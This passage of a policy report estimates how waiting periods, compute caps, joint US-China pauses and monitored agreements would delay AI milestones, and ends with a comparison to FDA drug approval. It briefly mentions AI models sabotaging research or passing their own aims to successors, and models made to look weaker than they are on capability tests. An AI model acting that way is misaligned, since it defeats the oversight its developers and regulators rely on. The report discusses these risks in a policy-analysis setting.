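All of these rules let a company sell the model during the wait, so they cost it no revenue directly. Under a 90-day wait, customers might have a new model before the company's own capability researchers did. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because society would see new capabilities before they sped up AI research.

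### Why the delay grows as takeoff speeds up

Suppose takeoff consists of five generations of models. Each generation requires the same amount of research, and each new model doubles the speed of research. If the first generation takes 6 months, the next four take 3, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 months, for a total of about 11.6 months. Now suppose the company has to wait before using each new model, including the one it has just finished when takeoff begins.

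If research stopped completely during the waits, five 14-day waits would add 70 days, or about 2.3 months, and five 90-day waits would add almost 15 months. A 14-day wait would lengthen the six-month generation by only 8%, but it would more than double the last one, which takes about 11 days.

These figures are upper bounds because researchers can keep working with an older model. In the example, the previous model is half as fast as the new one, so a 14-day wait loses the company only seven days of work with the new model. Over five generations, it loses about five weeks instead of ten.

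The table shows how many months each generation takes if the company always uses the newest model the rule permits. The last row shows the upper bound, which assumes no research happens during the waits.

| Generation | No rule | 14 days | 90 days | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.23 | 7.48 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 4.48 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 2.98 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
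| 5 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.48 | 2.25 |
| Total | 11.6 | 12.8 | 17.9 | 26.3 |
| Total if research stops | 11.6 | 13.9 | 26.4 | 56.6 |

The 90-day rule adds 6.3 months, well under half of its upper bound, and the nine-month rule adds 14.6 months, about a third of its upper bound. Longer waits add a smaller share of their upper bound because they overlap. Under the nine-month rule, the company finishes its second model while it is still waiting to use the first, so some months count towards both waits.

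The nine-month rule makes the first generation take 1.75 times as long and the fifth six times as long. When total compute is fixed, compute floors slow every generation by about the same proportion, so they add the most months to the first, which was the longest to begin with.

The rule has less effect if AI contributes little to research. If each new model made research only 10% faster than the previous one did, the company would lose about 9% of each wait, or roughly eight days out of 90. In general, if research with the new model goes *g* times as fast as with the older one, a wait of *w* days costs

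lost time = *w* × (1 − 1/*g*)

as long as the wait ends before the company finishes the next model. The AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development, because on their view it costs little.

The example leaves out steps that AI researchers cannot speed up. If a training run takes two months no matter who designed it, the fifth generation cannot take 11 days. The company would also need less help from its newest model during the run, so part of each waiting period would not slow development.

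If the 90-day rule begins in month 9, after the first two generations, it still adds 3.3 months, slightly more than half the delay it causes when it applies from the start. The rule then misses the long early generations but still applies to the short later ones, which it slows the most.

### The AI Futures Project's projections

Lifland used the AI Futures Model to estimate how far the shorter waits would shift the dates of two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research. The second, Top-expert-dominating AI, comes later.

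| Wait | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

In the forecasting model, the waiting period delays top-expert-dominating AI by roughly twice the length of a single wait, because the wait recurs. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training causes a delay of a few days, because it happens only once and leaves other research running.

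The five-generation example gives a delay of five weeks for a 14-day wait and 4.3 to 6.3 months for a 60- to 90-day wait, slightly more than Lifland's figures. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody has measured how many generations takeoff will contain or how much each one will speed up research. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he describes his assumptions for the longer wait as generous. He assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities.

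The AI Futures Project projects that progress under the nine-month age limit would be faster than under its compute floors at low capability levels and slower at high ones. This is an advantage of the age limit, since the group prefers extra time late in takeoff. The limit would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or pass its own aims to its successor. But the group considers a fixed age limit worse than a well-run cap on risk, which would let companies move faster when they had strong evidence of safety.

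In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Lifland and romeo (2026) distinguish such a lag from a freeze, under which companies are never allowed to use models above a chosen capability level for AI research. In the example, a freeze at the level of the starting model would make every generation take six months, because future models would not speed up research however capable they became. Takeoff would then last 30 months.

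The post rates a cap on research compute as about as good as a lag or slightly better, though it says this view may change. Setting politics aside, it favours using both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has most of its effect later. When a cap lengthens the time between new models, a fixed wait takes up a smaller share of each cycle, so a forecast with both rules can't simply add the two delays.

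### How much AI speeds up AI research today

The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's review of Anthropic, which drew on internal data and staff interviews. METR estimates that the pace of progress doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thinks AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If so, on the central estimate, progress without AI would have been at most 1.5 times the old rate, and AI multiplied the pace by between 1.3 and 2.

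A waiting period removes only the newest model's advantage over its predecessor. If the older model provides half of the total gain, the lost-time formula implies that a 14-day wait would set Anthropic back by 1.5 to 3.5 days, and a 90-day wait by 10 to 23 days. These figures probably understate the loss, because growing compute also drives capability and AI researchers do not make chips arrive sooner. At the growth rates in METR's simpler model, software would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast.

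The estimate surprised some specialists. According to Zvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR found no bottleneck to further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on vaguer problems, such as choosing a research direction, may be slower.

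By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reports that in October 2026 Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

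Writing more code does not produce a better model sooner if researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. This may explain part of the difference between Google and Anthropic, although the two studies also measured different things. On November 29, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. His remark may reflect newer models, or a looser definition of recursive self-improvement that counts any AI assistance. It weakens the October finding but can't replace it, because it doesn't include a measured speed-up.

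An August review by IFP found limited evidence that partial automation was speeding up AI progress in general. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration. The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of models. According to Zvi, someone who looks only at public releases can see a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

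Researchers lose little by waiting for the next model if Mythos was a one-time jump that did little to speed up later research. If the trend has steepened because each model helps produce a larger improvement than the last, they will lose more with each wait.

IFP cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar time budget. But this result on one problem does not show how much faster the whole company works. IFP also says that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at the current rate, for example because useful training data runs short.

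Even then, a waiting period could slow progress. If research is getting harder, a company may need ever better AI assistants just to maintain its pace. A waiting period would then push progress below the trend, so a forecaster cannot infer from a steady trend that the rule would cause no delay.

The companies expect AI to contribute more to its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI as already accelerating AI development, though not yet able to design its successor on its own. The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in November that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. If he is right, today's estimates are a poor guide to how much a rule that takes effect next year would delay AI development.

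### Problems with the rule

A rule based on a model's age needs a date on which training ends, and modern models often lack one because developers keep updating them. If every update restarts the nine-month wait, researchers may never be able to use an up-to-date model, but if updates don't restart it, a company could add new abilities to a model that has already completed the wait.

A threshold such as "significantly greater capabilities" creates a similar problem, because a company could make many improvements that are each too small to trigger a wait. The limit could instead be defined by capability, so that researchers may use any model no stronger than the best one the company had nine months ago. Lifland and romeo include this rule in their definition. It removes the dispute over dates, but regulators would need reliable tests, and companies would have a reason to make their models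 look weaker than they are.

Some waits will also overlap with ordinary testing. If a company would have tested a new model for 14 days before using it anyway, a 14-day waiting period that starts when training ends adds no delay.

Capabilities can also build up unused. Under the nine-month rule in the example, the company finishes its fifth model while its researchers are still using the second. The fifth would make research eight times as fast, so if the government repealed the rule that day, the next generation would take about six days instead of a month and a half. A sudden repeal could cause the kind of jump that worries critics of training pauses, even though training never stopped. A freeze could let more unused progress build up, because the gap between the best model and the one researchers may use has no limit. The government could reduce the danger by shortening the wait in stages.

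Enforcement requires auditors to decide which uses of AI count as AI research. Using a model to design training algorithms clearly counts, but using one to fix a bug in software that supports both customer services and experiments is harder to classify. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could draw workable distinctions after some trial and error.

Exemptions make the auditors' task harder, because a company could label capability research as safety research and let its newest model do it. One remedy the group suggests is to combine the age limit with its compute floor for published safety research, and to prohibit AI-assisted safety research outside that share. If the exemptions still proved too complicated or too easy to exploit, the group would drop them, and safety researchers would lose access to the best models as well.

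Auditors can enforce such a rule only if they can see what the models are doing. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that AI companies have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless a law attaches consequences to them. Anthropic's 14-day rule has even weaker backing because, according to Diario TI, the company presents its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Forecasters therefore have to allow for the chance that Anthropic abandons the rule just when it becomes burdensome.

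### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders propose limits on capability instead of a fixed wait. On November 22, Pachocki suggested that AI companies agree not to exceed certain capability levels until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that on November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

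In a forecast, such a limit would act as a training delay of unknown length. It would have no effect until the leading model reached the threshold, and would then stop further progress until monitoring improved. If the monitoring research took six months longer than the companies needed to reach the limit, capabilities would stall for about six months. As with Gan's cap on risk, the length of the delay would depend mainly on how quickly safety research advanced, whereas a waiting period has a fixed length.

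The proposal is still too vague for anyone to estimate the delay. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, it does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. It relies on agreement among AI companies, while Amodei wants legal requirements.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the agreement relied on perplexity alone, a company could keep improving its models through post-training while staying below the limit. OpenAI therefore proposes to combine it with other tests. Unless those tests detected such gains, the limit would not delay the milestones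 that depend on them.

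## Pausing alone and pausing with rivals

A country that pauses alone faces the same limit as a company that does. If only American companies stop, the milestone comes when their closest foreign rival reaches it. That date depends on how far behind Chinese laboratories are and how fast they could progress without American work to learn from.

### How long is the lead?

The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect an American pause to gain only about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan put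 the Chinese lag at "several months or more".

Other measures show almost no lead. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the AI models of China and the G7 as at parity. If the two sides are level, an American pause would cause very little delay. But a percentage on a leaderboard does not convert into months, and the Stanford comparison left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had but was withholding from general release. Estimates of the lead in months are rougher but closer to what forecasters need.

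### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

A lead of about six months and a catch-up time of a year seem to contradict each other. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, reconciles them by adding a second country, the follower, to the takeoff equation from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

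The second term is what the follower learns from the leader, for example by adopting its algorithms or training on its models' answers. Each month this closes a fixed share, δ, of the gap. The gap stays open as long as the leader keeps advancing. If the leader pauses, the gap narrows, so the follower learns less each month until only its own research moves it forward.

If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

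T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

where *u* is the ratio of learning to own research at the moment of the halt. A six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up imply that *u* is about 3.9, so the follower owes about 80% of its progress to the leader. On its own research alone it would need about 30 months to close the gap, and at its old speed six. With fading help it closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

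Gan's full model, in which compute grows and better models speed up research, puts the share of borrowed progress at 81%. Nobody has measured this share. Gan chose the parameters to match the AI Futures Project's two estimates, and the result is sensitive to those estimates. In the simpler formula, a four-month lead gives a share of 94% and an eight-month lead gives 58%. The fitted model also gives the follower only as much research capacity of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would provide. That seems low for China, so the true share may well be smaller.

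### What a lone pause delays

A follower that catches up with a paused leader still has to advance from there to top-expert-dominating AI. If the leader stops for good at the Automated Coder, where takeoff begins in Gan's scenario, the follower catches up in month 12 and then continues alone, at about 13% of the speed the leader would have had with the same model on the same date. By Gan's equation, the follower would reach that milestone around month 48, 30 months later than the leader would have at full speed.

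By contrast, a follower that learns nothing from the leader and keeps pace through its own research draws level in month 6 and finishes in month 24, so the leader's permanent halt delays the milestone by six months, the length of the lead. The lead is therefore the maximum delay only if the rival would move as fast without the leader. A forecaster who thinks Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American work should expect a longer delay from an American halt.

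Few governments would keep a pause in place while a rival overtook them. The AI Futures Project assumes that the United States would speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. In Gan's scenario, this allows a 12-month pause. American companies then restart with a compute overhang, and the end of takeoff is delayed by only about five months.

Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than stopping. In the model, the leader finishes first as long as it spends at least 0.85% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. At that minimum, takeoff lasts about 47 months, but the follower draws level just as the leader finishes, leaving the leader no room to respond.

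The leader's margin also depends on when the delay comes. Compute floors that leave 5% for capability research spread the delay over the whole takeoff, and the leader could halt at any point for at least 4.5 months before the follower caught up. A cap on risk slows development most near the end, and the minimum margin falls to 1.5 months. The late delay that the AI Futures Project prefers may therefore be the hardest to sustain against a rival that doesn't slow down.

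Better security could allow a longer pause. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign intelligence services. If they improved their security while slowing down, they might end up further ahead than if they had raced.

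### Competing companies

Companies in one country face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies that each choose how much compute to spend on capability research. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When they choose separately, they put half their compute into research and finish takeoff in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch takeoff to 69 months. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly.

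The 69 months should not be used in a forecast as the likely effect of coordination. In the scenario, a full-speed takeoff has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and companies that believed the danger was smaller would agree on a faster pace. The model also leaves out the benefits to customers. Its common rule leaves about 0.06% of compute for capability research, which is nearly a full stop.

A leader with a foreign rival cannot keep this pace and stay ahead. In the two-country model, a leader at 0.06% loses its lead after about 13.6 months. If the leader keeps its usual safety research and weighs the danger from both countries, the best constant share that preserves its lead is 2.5%. By the same equation, takeoff then takes about 38 months. An American rule binding every company could still add substantial time in this scenario, but much less than the 51 months that coordination adds without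 a follower.

Existing commitments between companies do not limit speed. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties, and Gan's model predicts that it will not slow development because each company still gains as much from moving fast as it did before.

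### An agreement that has to survive cheating

If both countries pause, neither loses its position, so the limit on a lone pause no longer applies. The agreement lasts only while neither side finds it worthwhile to resume in secret. Gan works through a three-year joint pause that begins at the Automated Coder, with the follower six months behind.

1. **Time to respond.** If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier, and the leader has that long to find out and restart. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a later secret programme moves faster. It would need 8.6 months if it began in month 12 and 5.74 if it began in month 24, although the visible gap has not changed.
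2. **Temptation.** Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other never responds, 1.0 in an open race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.
3. **Deterrence.** Inspectors discover cheating at random, and more monitoring means they discover it sooner. If they discover it in time, the other side restarts and the cheating country gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when inspectors have about a 32% chance of catching it in time, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.
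4. **Cost.** Each country gains 1.5 by pausing together instead of racing, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance. At the cost Gan assumes, the required monitoring becomes too expensive once the time to respond falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

The table shows how the date moves when one input changes. The last column, calculated from Gan's takeoff equation, shows how much later top-expert-dominating AI arrives if both sides return to full speed when the agreement stops holding.

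| Scenario | Agreement holds until | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | 9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 | 18 months |
| Both sides verifiably do the same safety research | Month 25.5 | 14 months |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 | 5 months |
| Follower owes 41% of its progress to the leader, not 81% | Month 2.5 | 1 month |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins | None |

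If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement might last the full three years. After month 31.8, a cheating follower could not catch up before the planned restart, so the model no longer applies. A full 36-month pause would delay the end of takeoff by 21.6 months.

These results all come from a scenario with invented payoffs and costs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control. Some of the choices probably make agreement look too hard. For example, losing the lead at the frozen frontier is decisive in the model, but a leader that did nothing throughout the pause would still finish takeoff first, in month 39.6. If finishing first is decisive instead, a follower would gain little by cheating.

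Other modelling choices make agreement look too easy. The model includes the cost of inspections but not the risk that they reveal secrets to the other side, which some scholars consider the main reason that arms control is rare. It also leaves out any increase in the leader's temptation to break the agreement as its compute grows. In the model, if a secret American programme needed only 12 months of full-speed progress to win, the agreement would hold only until month 12.4, and the limit would be the same for two equally capable countries.

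The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. As long as compute grows during a joint pause, each side has less and less time to react to cheating. An agreement that also limited compute growth would slow this decline and leave less overhang when the pause ended.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement, so the scenario delays it by ten years. The scenario delays top-expert-dominating AI, which must come before superintelligence, by only about five years.

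Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, describes the agreement in stages. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and produce. They then trace the existing chips and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. In the early 2030s, companies keep training stronger models, but below a ceiling that both countries raise together. The pause in 2035 gives researchers time to use expert-level AI, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more capable systems safe.

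This slowdown affects capability far more than economic impact. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the US economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33 in the scenario. A forecaster who dates milestones by economic growth might see no delay.

The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. If the delay were the full ten years and the other outcomes stayed the same, that would push back the average forecast date for superintelligence by six months to two years. The authors want the plan to succeed, but the odds they give it are modest. Axios' *First look* quotes the group as saying it is still worth recommending what would be good "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

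The plan may also come too late to control the milestone it targets. Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automating AI research is the end of 2028, a year before the agreement in the scenario. If he is right, the two countries would have to negotiate during takeoff, when they could lose most of the benefit by signing a few months late. He now favours starting with American rules and then inviting China to match them.

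### MIRI's proposed halt

Scher and colleagues want a longer pause that starts earlier, before AI can automate its own research. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban would prevent developers from even repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the limit. Anyone who owned more than 16 top-end chips of the time, together worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

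Limits on compute alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after five years a developer could reach the same capability with less than a two-hundredth of the compute, and inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters. The draft therefore also restricts research on general AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues think this restriction is enforceable because only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the skills to contribute.

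The proposal covers the whole world because any narrower pause would end when the next developer caught up. Scher and colleagues expect an American pause to last about six months before a Chinese company catches up, and a pause by both countries to last perhaps a couple of years before a third country does. Only a global agreement could delay superintelligence for decades. When that pause ended would depend on progress in safety research and on agreement that the methods work, so nobody can predict the date. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

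Plan A and the MIRI proposal differ mainly on who should do the safety research. Plan A predicts that expert-level AI will solve the problem within years. Scher and colleagues consider that an irresponsible gamble, since the AI may be unsafe or unable to solve the problem quickly. Kokotajlo agrees that a decade would probably be too short if only people did the work. Forecasting the length of a joint pause therefore requires forecasting how useful AI will be for safety research.

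### Hidden chips, inspections and broken promises

A government could hide chips and train a model in secret. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which is plausible because most AI chips sit in data centres too large to hide. The AI Futures Project also calculates that a secret effort with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and Plan A is meant to finish before then.

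The second depends on how fast algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, 1.5% of the chips could train within four years what the entire stock could train at the start. Plan A would also require companies to publish their AI research, so a secret project could use it. Publication would remove the secrecy that normally drives the race, and in Gan's model of competing companies, that is enough to slow them to the coordinated pace. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that falling compute requirements would eventually make a verified agreement impossible, and mentions some easy ways to slow the decline. MIRI proposes restricting the research itself, which is much more intrusive.

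Inspectors also need tools that don't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten estimates that they are one to two years away. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre. If so, money is unlikely to be the obstacle, but a government may still refuse to let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable facilities.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, raises the concern that governments with access to every data centre could read almost everything people do with AI. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work if far more of the traffic stayed private, and that the alternatives would probably bring worse surveillance.

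The essay's main objection is that the plan never explains how the two governments would settle disputes. When a Chinese company makes a risky discovery in the scenario, the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. Such disputes take place under mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's AI data centres but would lose its own. Kokotajlo said in his interview that the purpose is to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it collapses, because the two sides could otherwise resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much compute.

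If the threat worked, it would remove much of the compute growth that drives Gan's clock. But the essay points out that missile launches show up on radar, while experts would probably disagree about whether a rival had begun a dangerous takeoff. A country that relied less on AI chips might also trigger the destruction to weaken its rival. Kokotajlo answers that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the current situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure.

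China may not want an agreement. Plan A assumes that China would fear falling permanently behind, but the essay doubts that a confident country with an eight-month lag would accept such an invasive deal. Kokotajlo concedes that this would weaken his argument, but replies that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. In Gan's model, however, agreements between near equals are the hardest to sustain, and they can begin only if monitoring is cheap or a secret advance takes a long time to become decisive.

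Even a signed agreement may not last. Astral Codex Ten cites the US-Russian nuclear arms treaties START and New START, which held for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. This history is one reason Plan A is meant to finish within a decade or two. If a joint pause at the start of Gan's takeoff collapsed after two years and both countries returned to full speed, top-expert-dominating AI would arrive about 12 months late.

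## Drug approval in the United States

Government review of AI models is too recent to show how years of oversight affect a technology. Companies have needed clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new drugs since 1938, and for more than fifty years economists have measured how much the agency's rules delay new medicines.

### Testing time and review time

A company that finds a promising compound first tests it in laboratories and animals. It then submits a plan for human trials to the FDA, which can stop the trials or order changes. Human trials usually have three phases:

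- Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, mainly to find a safe dose.
- Phase 2 looks for side effects and signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients.
- Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

The company then files a new drug application, and FDA staff decide whether the evidence shows that the drug is safe and does what the company claims. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*.

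Trials usually take much longer than the review, and their length depends on the disease. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials. The trial of a treatment for advanced disease took three years, while the trial for early disease took 18 years because most of the patients lived for many years and the researchers had to wait to see whether the treatment prolonged their lives.

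Regulators can therefore delay a drug by asking for more evidence or by taking longer to judge it. If the trials take seven years and the review takes one, halving the review time shortens the total by six months, or about 6%. A company would run some trials even if no law required them, to find out whether its drug works. The rules add only the trials it would not otherwise have run, and nobody can observe which those are.

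A longer process does not have to permanently reduce the number of new drugs each year. A company can test one drug while the FDA reviews another, just as an AI company may be able to train its next model during a review. Suppose companies start work on 40 successful drugs a year, each of which takes two years, and a new rule raises the time to eight years. No new drugs arrive for six years, and then 40 a year arrive again, each six years late. If the number stays low after that, companies must be starting fewer projects or succeeding less often.

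### The 1962 law and the fall in new drugs

Before 1962, a manufacturer had to show only that a drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to block it. Then thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had kept off the US market, caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required proof that a drug worked, put human trials under FDA control and removed the 180-day limit. The FDA could now keep a drug off the market by not deciding. The June 2026 AI order is closer to the pre-1962 rule, because it limits the government's early access to 30 days.

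In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted new drugs before and after the law. Some were new chemical entities, which contain a compound that no company has sold before. Most of the others were combinations of existing compounds.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
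| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of compounds on the market. That number depends on how many prescriptions pharmacies fill and how much people spend on doctors. Each year companies close part of the gap:

new compounds this year = *k* × (compounds wanted − compounds already developed)

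Peltzman used market figures from about two years earlier, because development took about two years then. The model, fitted to the years 1948–62, explained 80% of the variation in new compounds, with *k* at about two-thirds. For the years after 1962, it predicted 41 new compounds a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman concluded that the law accounted for the entire fall. He put the net cost to consumers, after allowing for money no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

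Drug discovery may have been slowing down regardless of the law. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. In Peltzman's model, changes in the market account for that drop, but the model has no variable for how many promising compounds chemists had left to find. With four coefficients fitted to 15 years of data, it cannot rule out that the easiest discoveries were running out. Thalidomide may also have made companies more cautious, even without a new law.

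A comparison with Britain partly tests the law's effect, because British companies drew on the same science under different rules. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as British companies in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. For the same years, Peltzman's model implies that the law cut American introductions by 66%. If Britain shows what would have happened without the law, the law explains most of the fall in American introductions, and a general slowdown may explain some of the rest.

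Peltzman thinks the British comparison understates the effect. Most British companies that developed new compounds also sold in the United States, so the cost of American trials could make them abandon a drug for both markets. But the comparison could also overstate the loss, since some of the drugs missing from the American count in 1966–71 were only delayed.

### Late drugs and missing drugs

Researchers called the American delay the "drug lag". Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. *The drug lag* (1989) later found a much smaller gap for 1977 to 1987, with 70 drugs available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

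Drugs still reached Britain earlier. Britain was first to introduce 114 new drugs, and the United States was first to introduce 41. Among drugs that both countries eventually had, Britain's lead averaged 60.7 months when it was first, and the American lead averaged 28.9 months when the United States was first. If the 155 drugs counted here are the ones both countries eventually had, American patients waited about three years longer on average. Britain's lead in respiratory drugs was 5.1 years.

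This lag is a poor measure of the time that American regulation added. Britain also regulated drugs, so the comparison shows only the difference between two systems. Companies decide where to apply first, and some American firms launched abroad because they expected a long wait at home. The three-year lag therefore reflects these choices as well as slower decisions and heavier demands for evidence.

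The later figures suggest that many of the missing drugs were only delayed. But total introductions in the United States did not recover as the example of a longer pipeline predicts. They were slightly lower in 1967–70 than in 1963–66, and stayed well below their 1950s level into the 1970s. Something was also reducing the number of drugs that companies developed.

### When long trials discourage research

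Budish and colleagues studied how the length of trials affects which projects companies choose. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for one when they discover a compound, well before they can sell it. A drug that needs a three-year trial therefore has at most 17 years of protected sales, while one that needs an 18-year trial has at most two. Investors may also care less about distant profits than society does.

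Cancer research is well suited to studying this effect because trial length depends on how long patients survive. Budish and colleagues matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with the patients who could join them.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |

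Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, and prevention trials take the longest to produce results. Across cancer types and stages, a ten-percentage-point increase in five-year survival was associated with 8.7% fewer trials, and the pattern held after adjusting for the number of patients.

Companies might run fewer trials for early cancers because they see less demand for the treatments or because early cancers are harder to treat. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts blood-cell counts and related measures as evidence that a drug works, so a trial does not have to wait for patients to die. Among these cancers, better survival did not go with fewer trials. Overall, they had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Among the deadliest cancers, where any trial is short, blood cancers and other cancers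 had similar numbers of trials. This is what one would expect if trial length causes the difference.

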